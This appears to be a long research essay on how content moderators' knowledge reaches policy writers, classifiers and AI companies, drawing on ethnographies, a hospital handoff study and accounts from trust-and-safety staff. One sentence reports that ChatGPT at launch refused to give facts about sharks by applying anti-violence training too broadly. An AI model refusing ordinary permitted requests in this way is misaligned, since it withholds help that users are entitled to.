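People can cooperate without settling all their differences. *Institutional Ecology, 'Translations' and Boundary Objects* (Star and Griesemer, 1989) examines the early years of the Museum of Vertebrate Zoology at Berkeley. Annie Alexander, a wealthy amateur naturalist, founded the museum in 1908 and chose Joseph Grinnell as its director. Grinnell wanted evidence about how the environment affects evolution, but he depended on amateur collectors, paid field hands and university administrators, most of whom had other concerns.

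Star and Griesemer attribute the museum's success partly to Grinnell's exacting instructions for collecting and describing specimens, which people could follow without sharing his theories. They also credit what they call boundary objects, which are "plastic enough to adapt to local needs" but remain recognizable to everyone who uses them. They identify four types, including repositories, such as a collection of specimens, and standardized forms. Grinnell could use a bird as data even if the person who shot it saw it as a trophy, as long as the collector had written down where it came from.

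Labels, golden sets and enforcement guidelines look like boundary objects. A moderator uses a label to finish a case and a model trainer uses it as a training example, and neither needs to know much about the other's job. Grinnell instructed people to record what the recipient would need while they still had the specimen in front of them, and doing the same could make labels more useful. For example, a review screen could ask which detail decided the case. Moderators don't need that answer themselves, so their employer would have to allow time for them to give it.

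Flexible reading can also hide mistakes. Suppose a moderator marks a post "no action" because it breaks no written rule, even though it is obviously part of a scam. A trainer at another company could take the label to mean the post is harmless and use it to teach a classifier to ignore similar scams. Neither person has misused the form, and neither would have any reason to notice the mistake.

In *Ceci n'est pas un objet-frontière ! Réflexions sur l'origine d'un concept* (2010), Star objected that researchers were using her idea too loosely. They had concentrated on flexible interpretation and neglected the rest of it, including how groups keep moving between a vague common version of an object and more precise versions for their own work. By that standard, a dataset that an AI company buys once and never discusses with the people who labeled it hardly counts as a boundary object. Grinnell,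 by contrast, ran the museum for three decades and could revise his instructions when collectors got them wrong. Many of his collectors were also enthusiasts who had chosen the work, so the museum is an easier case than moderation, where people work through a queue.

### A handoff that researchers could measure

Hospitals have better numbers on handoffs than any of these settings. A doctor finishing a shift has to tell the next one what they know about each patient, and omissions are common. In *Changes in Medical Errors after Implementation of a Handoff Program*, Starmer, Spector and colleagues (2014) tested a structured method called I-PASS with residents, who are doctors in specialist training. Nine pediatric training programs in the United States and Canada, with 36 to 182 residents each, took part between 2011 and 2013.

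Each letter stands for one part of the handoff. The outgoing doctor says how ill the patient is, summarizes the case, lists what needs doing, and explains what might go wrong and how to respond. The incoming doctor then repeats back what they understood. The hospitals also trained the residents, had senior doctors observe their handoffs, and ran a campaign to keep the method in use.

The researchers compared 10,740 admissions from before and after the change. Medical errors fell by 23%, from 24.5 to 18.8 per 100 admissions. Preventable adverse events, which are injuries caused by errors, fell by 30%, from 4.7 to 3.3. Unpreventable injuries hardly changed, as one would expect if better handoffs were responsible. Spoken handoffs took about as long as before, at 2.4 minutes per patient before the program and 2.5 afterwards.

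AHRQ PSNet, a US government website on patient safety, calls I-PASS the gold standard for handoffs. In the study, errors fell significantly at six of the nine sites. However, there was no comparison group of hospitals that carried on as usual, so other safety improvements in the same period could explain some of the fall. Every hospital also introduced the whole program, so it's unclear whether the checklist would have worked without the training and observation. A company that copied only the checklist might benefit much less.

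In the invented umbrella case, an equivalent handoff might start with the moderator telling the AI team how serious the threat is, what happened at the bus stop, and what to do with similar comments. The contingency plan would be to drop the rule if the phrase became a harmless joke, or to look for rain clouds if people stopped using the word "umbrella". The policy writer would then explain the rule back, perhaps as "treat any mention of an umbrella and a day as a threat", and the moderator could object at once that the boy's friends make the same jokes. For a stricter check, the policy writer could judge ten new comments while the moderator watched.

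Both doctors in a hospital handoff belong to the same profession, know the same terms and want the patient to recover. In Carlile's scheme, the boundary between them is mostly syntactic, the easiest kind to cross. They also discuss one patient at a time, and the incoming doctor will see that patient within hours and may notice if something doesn't match the handoff. Moderators have to pass on patterns from thousands of cases to people who have a different employer, higher status and a different vocabulary, and who may not use the information for months. If a policy writer misunderstands, the first sign could be a user's complaint about a model's answer, and by then the moderator may be working on another client's queue.

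## Interviews and ethnographies: what moderators know and whether rule writers hear it

Researchers have interviewed moderators since the early 2010s, mostly about how the job affects them and how companies treat them. These studies are much more relevant here than research on photocopier repair or hospital handoffs, but few set out to study how moderators' knowledge reaches rule writers. Interviewees usually mention it while talking about something else.

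### The weekly meeting at MegaTech

*Behind the Screen*, Sarah T. Roberts's 2014 dissertation, lists the skills that content moderation requires. Moderators must know the site's rules and the relevant laws, judge what its audience will consider acceptable, and understand the cultures of the platform and its users, which may be far from their own. Some do this in a second language. Collins would count much of this as collective knowledge, so a moderator on another continent has to learn it secondhand.

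Between June 2012 and January 2013, Roberts interviewed seven people, some of whom broke nondisclosure agreements by talking to her. Three had reviewed videos at a large Silicon Valley company she calls MegaTech. They were recent graduates of well-known universities, and MegaTech took them on through outside contractors for one year. After a three-month break they could return for a second year, and then they had to leave. The company therefore lost each contract moderator's experience within about two years unless it hired them permanently. Max Breen (all names are pseudonyms) knew of only two colleagues who were hired that way, including an Arabic speaker with a master's degree.

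Breen reviewed 1,500 to 2,000 videos a day, or less than 20 seconds each over eight hours. He mostly looked at rows of still images and pressed a key for the rule that applied. A group of permanent employees called Security and Policy, or SecPol, wrote the detailed rules and kept them secret from users. Moderators met SecPol once a week. Breen repeatedly objected to a rule under which blackface did not automatically count as hate speech. SecPol "always let me have my say", he told Roberts, but never changed the rule.

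These moderators had a better channel than most, but no policy changed as a result. SecPol may have had good reasons, since a blanket rule might have removed historical films or news reports about blackface. Roberts interviewed nobody from the group, so its actual reasons are missing.

Josh Santos, who did the same job about a year later, noticed that moderators kept up graphic footage of the war in Syria so that the world could see it, but had to remove very similar footage of Mexico's drug war. SecPol did not consider the Mexican footage newsworthy enough. Santos blamed one SecPol member's passion for the Middle East. By his account, rules changed only when the company faced legal trouble or bad publicity. He recalled that MegaTech wrote a policy on foreign terrorist organizations after a newspaper reported that it was hosting al-Qaeda's videos.

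Santos had more success changing a procedure. Moderators had a cumbersome process for alerting the authorities to videos in which people threatened suicide. He introduced a quicker one, and more of his colleagues began to use it. He said the authorities credited the team with preventing nine suicides, out of roughly 800 videos. But he had stopped volunteering for extra projects, because he had seen talented colleagues finish theirs, present them and then leave when their contracts ended.

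The interviews also show large gaps in what moderators know. Caitlyn Brooks, three months into the job, made decisions about Syrian footage without understanding the war. Santos learned what had happened after a suicide report only when the outcome was good. Breen knew about "dare videos", in which strangers persuade children to do things they don't realize are sexual, but his team found thousands of them because one user kept reporting them. An AI company would have learned a lot from Breen about how such requests sound, and possibly more from that user.

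Roberts interviewed the MegaTech moderators by video call and did not watch them work, so she may have missed habits they no longer noticed, just as the engineers in Forsythe's study missed such habits. Jacobin's *The Internet's Invisible Cleanup Crew* (2019) recounts that she later interviewed moderators in Manila for her 2019 book, also called *Behind the Screen*.

### FanBase, where moderators helped make the rules

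The most favorable case comes from a mid-sized American platform made up of millions of chat rooms, which Roberts, Wood and Eadon (2023) call FanBase. For *We Care About the Internet; We Care About Everything*, they interviewed 19 of the roughly 40 members of its trust and safety team in late 2020. FanBase employed its moderators directly and, according to its head of policy, paid team members an average of $90,000 a year.

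New moderators spent 60 days in onboarding. They took classes, watched experienced colleagues and then did the job while a colleague watched them. Once established, they had to handle 500 user reports a week, which allows nearly five minutes for each. A report could concern a whole chat room, so the comparison with Breen's videos is rough. After six months, moderators chose a specialty and began a research project on it. Experienced staff could form squads for subjects such as extremism, self-harm and cybercrime. The policy team was one of these squads, so the people who wrote the rules belonged to the same department as those who applied them.

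The moderators could easily explain some of what they knew. Katie Warner, who led the anti-extremism squad, said she first worked out whether a user was reporting a person, a message, an image or a whole room, and why, because the answers determined what she looked for. Miles Pham had much less to say about how he recognized gore, which he did in under two seconds from his own physical reaction. A policy writer could turn Warner's description into a guideline almost unchanged, but teaching what Pham did would require pictures and a lot of practice.

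FanBase also gave moderators ways to share doubts. They could ask questions in the team's chat room or at a manager's office hours, and before deleting a very large room they had to get a colleague's agreement in a second-opinion channel. Such a channel could be very useful to anyone building a classifier, because it would contain the reasons people hesitated, which a set of labels leaves out.

The best example of moderators shaping a rule came from the 2020 US presidential election. False claims that the election had been stolen were spreading in right-wing chat rooms, and the team debated what to do. Adrian Williams, an analyst, recalled them discussing whether to act against individual users or whole rooms, and how severely. Most of them leaned left, so they also asked whether they were being too harsh on these rooms or, for fear of seeming biased, too lenient. They talked for an hour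 or two without reaching a real conclusion. Williams thought they ended up warning some users that the claims were false.

Roberts and colleagues describe this as a first attempt at a company-wide policy on misinformation, and stress that FanBase included frontline moderators even though a few senior people could have settled it more easily. The result is modest and known from one person's recollection, and it's unclear whether a written rule followed. A finished rule such as "warn users who spread false election claims" would not have shown that the people debating it had considered punishing whole rooms, or that they distrusted their own politics.

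FanBase had unusual reasons to listen. A few years earlier, far-right extremists had used its chat rooms to plan a violent white supremacist event, and the publicity had damaged the company's reputation. FanBase founded the anti-extremism squad in response. Loren Smith, a member of the policy team, said the chat rooms also made it easier to see who knew whom and how people normally talked.

Growth was already making these habits harder to keep. Amir Bahar, a specialist, remembered when about ten people could sit in a circle, talk for 10 or 20 minutes and leave with a shared understanding that nobody wrote down. During the pandemic the team grew from 23 to 40, and the company set up a formal policy team. These changes probably put more of FanBase's knowledge in writing, where an AI company could read it. They also moved FanBase a step closer to having some people write rules and others apply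 them.

Smith, who had been a moderator before joining the policy team, saw a bigger gap between moderators and engineers. Engineers could sit in on moderation sessions, but they didn't understand the problems in the same way because they didn't do the job every day. So even at FanBase, moderators' knowledge may have reached the rules more easily than it reached the software.

The study may make FanBase look better or more typical than it was. Several of the warmest remarks came from supervisors and policy staff, who were describing their own management. Ten of the 19 interviewees had been there for seven months or less. All the moderators worked in the United States, which left gaps in the team's knowledge of other languages and communities.

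### When one company writes the rules and another applies them

FanBase was moving from one of Robyn Caplan's three types of moderation toward another. Caplan's *Content or Context Moderation?* distinguishes the types using interviews with 10 platforms. At artisanal platforms, such as Vimeo and Patreon, small in-house teams review content by hand and tend to develop policy in the same place. Industrial platforms, such as Facebook, have huge review operations and keep policy separate from enforcement. Community-reliant platforms, such as Reddit, leave most enforcement to volunteers. Small teams can consider context more easily, while large ones need consistency.

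The weekly "edge cases" meeting that TSPA describes is artisanal. TSPA uses it to illustrate how a small team might work, so it isn't evidence that most small teams hold one. TSPA also says industrial platforms often keep an artisanal process for difficult cases. For example, reviewers might use a simple rule to decide whether a comment is a threat, and specialists might then consider whether the threat is credible. The invented umbrella comment would be handled this way.

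MegaTech doesn't fit neatly into either type, because its moderators had separate jobs from the rule writers but met them every week. Outsourcing usually removes the meeting as well. Companies send much of their review work to countries such as the Philippines and Kenya, while people in richer countries develop most of the guidelines, as HIIG's *Inside content moderation* (2025) points out. (HIIG is an internet research institute in Berlin.)

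The contracts help to explain why so little of what moderators know reaches the platforms. *Who moderates my social media?* (Ahmad, 2023) draws on 35 interviews in India in early 2019, nine of them with moderators. In the contracts Ahmad describes, the platform develops the policies and manages training, while the supplier handles matters such as wages, leave and workplace disputes. The contracts measure work by volume and time, so a supplier has little to gain from telling the platform that a rule is bad and could lose out if the discussion slows its staff down.

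Moderators in India also sign nondisclosure agreements when they are recruited, and many have job titles such as "process executive" or "system analyst". An AI company searching for people with moderation experience could easily miss them, and those it found might not be free to describe their work. Ahmad had great difficulty reaching moderators, and no international social media company took part.

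Speed targets affect what moderators can learn from a case and what they record about it. One moderator told the labor rights group Equidem that he had to average 7 to 12 seconds per case, according to IHRB's *Content moderation is a new factory floor of exploitation*. The Initiative for Digital Public Infrastructure mentions a young man in the Philippines with a quota of 25,000 pictures a day, or more than 50 a minute in an eight-hour shift. Both are second-hand accounts of individuals, so they don't establish an average. But a moderator working at anything like these speeds couldn't investigate who had posted a picture or why.

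Performance targets can change what moderators decide. NRI Affairs' *Hard labour conditions of online moderators* summarizes an interview study in which moderators had seconds to decide and had to be at least 95% accurate. A 28-year-old Indian moderator who reviewed audio said they would never recommend showing an item to fewer people, because that took too long. If others do the same, their labels record the quickest acceptable action rather than the one they think best. A classifier trained on those labels would also learn to avoid this milder penalty, and quality checks would miss the problem if the checkers accepted the quicker action as correct.

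Vendor moderators may also lack the local knowledge others expect of them. For *Content Moderation in the Global South*, Elswah, Bhatia and Thakur (2025) spent 18 months studying the moderation of Maghrebi Arabic, Kiswahili, Tamil and Quechua. They interviewed moderators, users, advocates and company representatives, and surveyed 562 frequent social media users. They found that companies often give moderators from one country posts from the whole region, including posts in dialects they don't speak, which causes many mistakes. Some moderators get English posts from anywhere in the world.

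JamiiForums, a Tanzanian platform, instead assigns moderators to content in their native language. Its users seem more satisfied, though Elswah and colleagues doubt whether a much larger platform could copy this approach. They also met local language researchers who had built datasets for particular dialects and felt ignored by technology companies. For some languages, an AI company might therefore learn more from these researchers than from the moderators who officially cover the region.

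In the same study, users said they changed letters, substituted emojis or posted random material alongside a sensitive post because they expected platforms to remove it unfairly. Disguised spelling can help moderators identify a drug seller, but it can also come from someone whose harmless posts keep being removed. A red team could use these tricks in its tests, but a classifier that treated every disguise as evidence of a violation would penalize people who started disguising their posts because of earlier moderation mistakes.

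Colleagues' low opinions of vendor staff are another obstacle. Several of Roberts's interviewees complained about the work of Indian moderators and blamed cultural differences, according to the Oxford Internet Institute (2019). The interviewees may have been right about some mistakes, given what Elswah and colleagues found about dialects. But people who expect poor work from a team are unlikely to ask it what is wrong with the rules. Szulanski found that doubts about the source of knowledge mattered little, but he studied units of the same company.

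### What policy and product staff say about the gap

People higher up describe many of the same barriers. For *Content Moderation Futures*, Blackwell (2025) held six online workshops in June and July 2022 with 33 practitioners and researchers, including current and former staff of Meta, Twitter and Google. Nine had been paid or volunteer moderators. The participants listed the obstacles to good moderation, mapped how it works now, and redrew the maps as if money and technology were unlimited.

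One participant spoke of "the gap between policy and protocol". A policy expresses what a company considers harmful. Vendor reviewers need steps that will lead thousands of people to the same answer, and those steps can depart from what the policy's writers meant. Moderators are well placed to notice this because they see the posts for which the steps give an absurd result. The gap also matters for policy-as-prompt. An AI company that pasted the reviewers' steps into a classifier's instructions would copy the mistakes in them, and if it pasted in the policy instead, it would lose whatever the steps got right.

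Visiting a vendor isn't necessarily enough to learn what moderators know. Roberts, one of Blackwell's participants and a former Twitter researcher, said that moderators on such visits didn't seem free to speak, perhaps because of pressure from their managers. The moderators also saw such a small part of the process that they might not understand what the people building their tools were asking. Asking about a particular case, as Orr's technicians did with each other, could make the questions easier to understand, but it wouldn't make moderators freer to answer. Interviews away from the vendor's office, with a promise of anonymity, would have a better chance of getting them to speak openly.

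Platform staff may have little reason to make the effort to learn from moderators. Anne Disabato, a former product manager at Facebook and Twitter, said that working with Facebook's outsourcing sites was grueling and essential, but that performance reviews rewarded new features. Turnover among both moderators and platform staff makes the problem worse. A former Meta researcher said that many people on some of Facebook's safety teams left within a year. Moderators who had explained a problem to someone on such a team could soon have to explain it again.

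Moderators also compete for attention with better-connected people, who may have more influence on a rule even if they have seen the problem far less often. Mark Handel, a Meta researcher, and Del Harvey, formerly Twitter's head of trust and safety, included a priority route for "random issues encountered by friends of the C-suite" in their map of how moderation works. Santos had complained about the influence of newspapers at MegaTech.

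One participant's story comes closest to showing this kind of knowledge reaching a machine learning system. The participant, from the Middle East, worked unpaid with groups from several countries to compile lists of homophobic and transphobic terms for Facebook. Facebook said it would incorporate the lists into its language models, but the participant never saw them applied. Facebook may have used them, but the contributors had no way to find out, so they could not correct terms that the models misclassified or whose meaning had since changed.

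Blackwell recruited workshop participants partly through existing relationships, since talking to a stranger could have risked their jobs. She acknowledges that they were largely Western, white and highly educated, and that the most precarious workers were absent. This weakens the workshops as evidence of what vendor moderators think. The participant who said that moderators "don't feel they have a voice" was a researcher and program manager. Caplan also took part, so her agreement with Roberts and Blackwell is less independent than it appears from their three separate publications.

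### Asking the colleague who belongs to the group

Distance from the rule writers isn't always the problem. For the *Columbia Journalism Review*'s *Black in Moderation* (2023), Anika Collier Navaroli, a former policy specialist at Twitter and Twitch, interviewed six Black Americans who had worked in trust and safety. Between them, the six had worked at 12 technology companies, and some had led policy teams.

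None of the interviewees considered themselves an expert on race, but colleagues treated all of them as authorities on anti-Black hate speech. Managers asked several of them whether two forms of the same racial slur should count as the same word. One of them, Kai, had to argue that the Confederate flag was a hate symbol, against a white colleague who thought people had reclaimed it. Navaroli calls this "Compelled Identity Labor", where a company makes an employee speak for everyone who shares their identity.

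It was sensible to ask somebody about the slur, because the difference between the two forms depends on who is speaking to whom, which is collective knowledge in Collins's sense. But a company that relies on whichever employees happen to be present learns nothing about groups it hasn't hired from, and it treats one employee's opinion as the view of millions. It can also lose that employee. Kai eventually gave up deciding hate speech cases because of the strain of the arguments. The interviewees still thought it important to take part, and one said that such conversations needed the right people in them.

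Santos's complaint about the SecPol member who cared so much about the Middle East reminded Navaroli of Palestinian colleagues whose departments had pushed them into deciding complex and very personal political questions. Navaroli's account also suggests that SecPol may have treated Syria and Mexico differently because it had someone who could explain the Syrian conflict but no one who could explain the Mexican one. Santos, as a contractor, would have seen the difference in treatment but not the reason for it.

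Navaroli does not present the six interviews as representative, and the article doesn't say how the argument about the flag ended. It shows that companies use this channel, but not how often doing so changes a rule.

### Which knowledge got through

The studies document several kinds of knowledge, not all of it held by paid moderators.

| Kind of knowledge | Study | What carried it or blocked it |
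|---|---|---|
| Where a rule seems wrong | Roberts | A weekly meeting carried it to the policy group, which kept the rule |
| Where similar cases get different treatment | Roberts | Policy staff heard the complaint and defended the distinction |
| Which procedure causes delay | Roberts | A moderator introduced a faster one |
| How to handle something new | Roberts and colleagues | A team debate led to warnings for some users |
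| When a milder penalty would be better | NRI Affairs | Time pressure kept it out of the recorded decision |
| What a post means in a local dialect | Elswah and colleagues | Companies gave the post to someone who spoke another dialect |
| Which words are slurs in a region | Blackwell | Outside groups sent lists and never learned whether Facebook used them |
| What a slur or symbol means to its targets | CJR | Colleagues asked an employee from the targeted group |

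Only the faster procedure and the warnings clearly changed what a company did. In both cases the moderators could act on what they knew, or were in the room with people who could. Moderators at MegaTech had regular access to the rule writers and were heard, but they had no say in the decision and did not clearly change what the company did.

Moderators' objections that platforms rejected could be especially useful to an AI company, because no guideline contains them. A company that obtained MegaTech's rules would get the rule on blackface without Breen's argument against it. It could recover some of these arguments by asking former moderators which rules they argued against and what examples they used. It would still have to judge the arguments itself, since a moderator can be wrong about a rule and remember the dispute as managers not listening.

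Nearly all of this evidence comes mainly from people's memories. None of the studies compares a rule before and after moderators commented on it, and the platforms' side is often missing. The detailed accounts of meetings and debates come from two American workplaces, in 2012 and 2020, before companies began handing so much review to AI. Research in India and Africa widens the geographic coverage, but it covers targets, contracts and pay more than arguments over particular rules.

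Secrecy makes better evidence hard to get, though researchers are trying other methods. *Auditing African Content Moderators' Working Conditions* (2026) uses European data protection law, which gives people a right to see the personal data that companies hold about them. These records could show a moderator's targets and scores without relying on anyone's memory. They would be less likely to show why a platform changed a rule, because that discussion usually happens at a different company from the moderator's employer.

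## First-hand accounts: people who moved from social platforms to AI companies

People who leave a social media company can take what they know to another employer, including arguments they lost and habits nobody wrote down. Several have moved from trust and safety jobs at these companies to similar jobs at AI companies, and a few have described what proved useful there.

### Dave Willner's route to OpenAI

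Dave Willner started at Facebook in 2008, helping users reset their passwords. He then joined its original team of moderators, wrote its first systematic content policies and built the team that maintains them, according to *Dave Willner*, a short biography from the Stanford Cyber Policy Center. He left in 2013. From 2015 he built a policy team at Airbnb, where he also took on quality checks and training. After leaving Airbnb in 2021, he consulted for OpenAI and then became its first head of trust and safety.

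In 2010, Willner and about a dozen colleagues deleted posts by hand, using a one-page checklist of forbidden material such as nudity and praise for Hitler. The rules he began drafting eventually ran to hundreds of pages, and thousands of people, most of them at vendors, enforced them (Just Security, *Is Generative AI the Answer for the Failures of Content Moderation?*). Willner had moderated posts before he wrote the rules, so he didn't need anyone to explain the work to him. Someone who joins a vendor today is unlikely to both moderate posts and write the rules.

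### Why he thinks moderation fails

By March 2024 Willner had left OpenAI, and he gave a talk at Harvard that appears in Iyer's *Transcript* (2024). He separates the values behind a rule from classification, the work of sorting posts according to the rule. He thinks people argue about values because everyone has them, but that most failures come from classification.

In his examples, the aim was fairly easy to agree on. Around 2009 and 2010, Facebook was criticized for deleting photographs of mothers breastfeeding. Willner didn't find it hard to decide whether mothers should be able to post them, but he did find it hard to get moderators to distinguish those photographs consistently from other nudity. Similarly, a platform may want to let members of a group use a slur they have reclaimed, but a moderator then has to know who is speaking and to whom.

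Willner thinks people are bad at this partly because they can't keep a policy longer than about five or six pages in mind. Moderators read the rules, use them a couple of times and then rely on a rough version in their heads until they get in trouble with their boss. After a thousand decisions in a day, they almost certainly can't explain a particular one the next morning. Many also leave before they become experts. On Airbnb's outsourced trust and safety teams, people stayed about nine months on average.

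If he is right, an AI company that asks a moderator to explain the guideline will mostly hear the rough version. That could still be useful, because it shows which parts of the rule people actually use. A moderator asked to explain an ordinary decision would probably guess. Moderators should find it easier to remember the cases that fooled them, if only because so much of the work is dull.

Willner described a test at Facebook, which was building databases of known child sexual abuse images so that software could recognize copies. The company asked 12 full-time employees, who had been reporting such material for a year, to sort images into those they would report to the US national center for missing children and those they would not. They worked without talking to each other and agreed about 40% of the time. Willner said agreement was lower on most other subjects.

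### What the 40% could mean

Willner did not explain how Facebook calculated the 40% figure, and the result depends heavily on the method. When 12 people sort an image into two piles, even the most divided result, six against six, leaves 30 of the 66 possible pairs in agreement, or 45%. The figure therefore cannot be the average rate at which two of these employees agreed.

The figure could be the share of images on which all 12 gave the same answer, which is a much stricter test than whether any two agreed. If each employee independently gave the right answer 93% of the time, any two would agree on about 87% of the images, but all 12 would be right on only about 42% (0.93¹² ≈ 0.42). On this reading, the employees agreed often, though still not often enough for a decision this serious. Willner may instead have been quoting a score that corrects for agreement by chance, or remembering a rough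 number, since he had left Facebook more than ten years earlier.

In another of his examples, when Facebook first sent nudity review to India, the rules told moderators to remove a list of particular things and anything else that was sexually explicit. The new moderators immediately started removing photographs of people kissing and holding hands. They may well have agreed with each other about what "explicit" meant, but they didn't share Facebook's idea of it.

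### Whether there is anything to carry over

If experienced colleagues agree so little, an AI company that hires one of them may be getting one person's habits. Willner thinks the problem extends to AI training. People who rate a model's answers are also classifying content, and the model learns to copy their preferences. At launch, ChatGPT refused to give facts about sharks because OpenAI had trained it to avoid violence and it applied that training far too broadly. Willner was already working with OpenAI by then, so his experience was not enough to prevent this.

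If 12 raters each make occasional random mistakes, the majority will almost always be right, even if they seldom all agree. But a majority vote doesn't help if most raters understand a word differently from the people who wrote the rule, as happened with the photographs of people kissing.

Skilled moderators can also disagree about where to draw the line. Two of them might both notice that the poppy video comes from an account called "Natural Opium 4 U" but disagree about whether the name is enough to justify deleting it. A classifier trained on many such conflicting labels would learn an inconsistent rule. But either moderator could be very useful to a red team, which needs ideas about how sellers hide their offers and doesn't need its testers to agree.

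Willner's early work with GPT-4 gives this some support. He and a couple of engineers had the model read a written policy and apply it, and within a week or two it matched his decisions more than 90% of the time. (In 2023, OpenAI published a related method for refining policies.) His judgement was therefore consistent enough for a written policy to capture most of it. The agreement doesn't show that his judgement was good, since a model could match a consistently mistaken moderator just as well.

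OpenAI's own comparison is better evidence that moderators have real skill. In 2023, GPT-4 did about as well as people with light training, but experienced, well-trained moderators did better than both, as Just Security points out. Their higher scores suggest that experience gave them more than private habits. Models have advanced a great deal since, so the result is weaker evidence that moderators are still ahead.

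### An investigator who learned to spot fake faces

Ben Nimmo led threat intelligence at Meta and now investigates misuse of OpenAI's models. He traces networks of accounts rather than reviewing a queue of posts, so he was never a content moderator in the usual sense. But in OpenAI's *Event Replay* (2025), a recorded public conversation, he describes a skill that at first seemed tacit and was later built into software.

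Around 2019, propagandists began using an early kind of AI image generator to give fake accounts profile pictures of people who did not exist. Investigators were used to catching such accounts by searching for the original of a stolen photograph, but these pictures had no original. After about a week of studying them intensively, Nimmo's team could recognize the pictures at the size of a fingernail. The team also worked out that the eyes gave them away, because they were always in the same position, whichever way the face was turned. A colleague then built a tool that could find the pictures in bulk.

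In Collins's terms, much of this knowledge was relational, since the investigators could describe it once they had worked out what they were seeing. They had an advantage over Willner's 12 colleagues because they studied the pictures as a team and their answer was a physical feature that anyone could check. This happened before Nimmo joined OpenAI, so it shows how investigators' knowledge can become a classifier, but not that the knowledge in this case reached an AI company.

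At OpenAI, Nimmo could use his knowledge of particular groups, because many of the influence operations that the company caught using ChatGPT had already been running websites or social media accounts for years. Individual clues stopped being useful much sooner. In late 2023 investigators could spot fake accounts by the words "as an AI language model", but within months the phrase had become a joke that anybody might post. Nimmo also has a more general habit of looking for the new clues that people create when they hide old ones. For example, some operators delete the dashes that AI text is known for and leave garbled sentences behind.

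His platform experience also matters because an AI company sees only part of an operation. One ChatGPT user, probably connected to a Chinese government entity, asked for help with a proposal for a system to monitor Uyghurs' travel. OpenAI could see the proposal but had no evidence of whether anyone built the system. Someone who has watched similar operations on a platform has a better idea of what such a request could be for.

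In a conversation hosted by OpenAI, Nimmo said his team thinks about how to pass each lesson to the company's detection teams and into the training of its models. He gave no example of a model that changed as a result.

### From removing posts to writing answers

A former member of the safety team for Meta's generative AI recalls in Forum AI's unsigned essay *Speed-Running Content Moderation* that problems social media companies had faced over 15 years seemed to arrive all at once.

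The former staff member's experience with adversaries still applied in AI work. On platforms, people had misspelled slurs, put text inside images and used codes that changed weekly to evade moderation. The idea of defending a service in layers also still applied, though the layers are different. A platform can act when it hosts a post, ranks it, recommends it or sells advertising around it, and is usually stricter about posts it promotes itself. An AI company can check the user's request, shape the model in training and check the answer. The former staff member would put most of the effort into training and use the check on requests mainly to understand what the person needs.

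| | Moderating posts | Shaping a model's answers |
|---|---|---|
| What there is to judge | A finished post | A request, and an answer that doesn't exist yet |
| Main decision | Keep or remove | What to write, including whether to refuse |
| Useful signals | The content, and how it spreads between accounts | Mostly the conversation, with some signals from the account |
| Places to act | Hosting, ranking, recommendations, advertising | Requests, training, finished answers |

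The biggest loss in moving to an AI company was the data on how posts spread. Platforms had come to rely on behavior because wording was so easy to disguise. A misinformation classifier might make little use of a post's text and rely mostly on how fast and in what pattern people were resharing it. A private conversation with a chatbot has no resharing to measure. AI companies can still compare accounts, but they depend much more on the words. That ought to make frontline moderators, who spend their days reading disguised wording, more useful to these companies, and engineers who specialized in resharing patterns less useful.

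The essay also argues that platforms spent years asking whether a post should stay up or come down, whereas an AI company has to ask, "What should it say?" This contrast is slightly overstated, because platforms can also reduce a post's audience or, like FanBase, warn the user, and AI companies still make many yes-or-no decisions, such as whether to ban an account. But platforms seldom asked moderators to write a reply.

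Scams show how the work differs between platforms and AI companies. Nimmo's conversation at OpenAI includes a text message offering £300 a day for two hours of liking TikTok posts. A moderator who saw it on a platform could just delete it, but someone who pastes it into ChatGPT wants to know whether it is a scam and how to tell. People ask this sort of question millions of times a month. A good answer would explain that the text was unexpected and went to 19 people, which is not how TikTok recruits. Moderators who work on fraud probably know dozens of such signs, but labelling a message as a scam doesn't record them.

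Moderators may know much less about what a model should say next. If the user has already paid a scammer, the answer should cover what to ask the bank and which follow-up messages to ignore. Emotional dependency and mental health are even further from a moderator's experience. At OpenAI, Andrea Vallone led research on how models should respond to users who show signs of either, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI safety researcher joins Anthropic's alignment team*. A moderator who sees a post for a few seconds and never hears from its author again has little chance to learn which replies help. A counselor would know more about that, although a moderator might be better at noticing when someone is using coded language to talk about self-harm.

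Forum AI, which published the essay, evaluates how models answer difficult questions and has recruited specialists to set the standard. Forum AI says its network includes former cabinet secretaries, intelligence officials and health workers. Axios' *Campbell Brown co-launches Forum AI* (2025) names former Treasury Secretary Larry Summers and the historian Niall Ferguson among the first recruits. Neither list mentions moderators, even though one of the company's founders, Robbie Goldfarb, came from Meta's AI trust and safety team.

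### The same past, two explanations

Willner and the former Meta staff member disagree about what went wrong on social media. Willner thinks arguing about values distracted people from how badly they were classifying posts, while the former staff member thinks keep-or-remove decisions prevented a proper discussion of values.

Each explanation suits the work of the speaker's company. Willner went on to co-found Zentropi, which makes a small language model for classifying content (Berkman Klein Center's *Dave Willner*), and he was already working on such models when he gave the talk. Forum AI provides evaluation by experts. Both speakers may be right, but they are looking back over years of work, and their current work may affect which lessons they remember as important. Willner also blamed himself, opening the talk with an apology for the state of moderation.

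Moderators' own accounts describe both disagreements over values, such as Max Breen's argument with MegaTech about blackface, and classification problems, such as receiving posts in a dialect they don't speak. Just Security adds that companies could have employed moderators directly, paid them better and kept them long enough to become good at the job. The experience of Willner's 12 colleagues suggests that this would not be enough, since they were full-time employees from universities such as Stanford and Harvard, although they sorted images without discussing them. FanBase's moderators could ask for second opinions in a channel, but nobody has measured how often they agreed after using it.

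### Who gets to move

Most documented moves involve managers or specialists. Vinay Rao led analytics and detection at YouTube, and safety teams at Airbnb, Stripe and Google, before becoming Anthropic's head of safeguards (Tech Policy Press' *Vinay Rao*). Ella Irwin oversaw content moderation at Twitter until she resigned in 2023 (Cyprus Mail's *Twitter’s head of trust and safety says she has resigned*, 2023), then joined Stability AI, which makes image generators, as head of integrity (Best of AI's *X's former head of trust and safety Ella Irwin joins Stability AI*, 2024). The press seldom reports junior employees' new jobs, so some vendor moderators may have made similar moves that went unreported.

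Senior people don't always stay long enough to pass on what they know. Rao left Anthropic in April 2025, and his successor, Dave Orr, had worked on bringing language models to Google Assistant (Palazzolo, *Anthropic’s New Safety Lead; The Startup Making Nvidia’s Software Easier To Use*). OpenAI's head of ethics, Chloé Bakalar, left in August 2026 after less than a year (The Irish Times, *OpenAI’s head of ethics leaves start-up less than a year after joining*, 2026).

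AI companies can now also recruit people who learned the work at a competitor, which reduces their need to hire from social platforms. Vallone, who founded OpenAI's model policy team, moved to Anthropic in January 2026.

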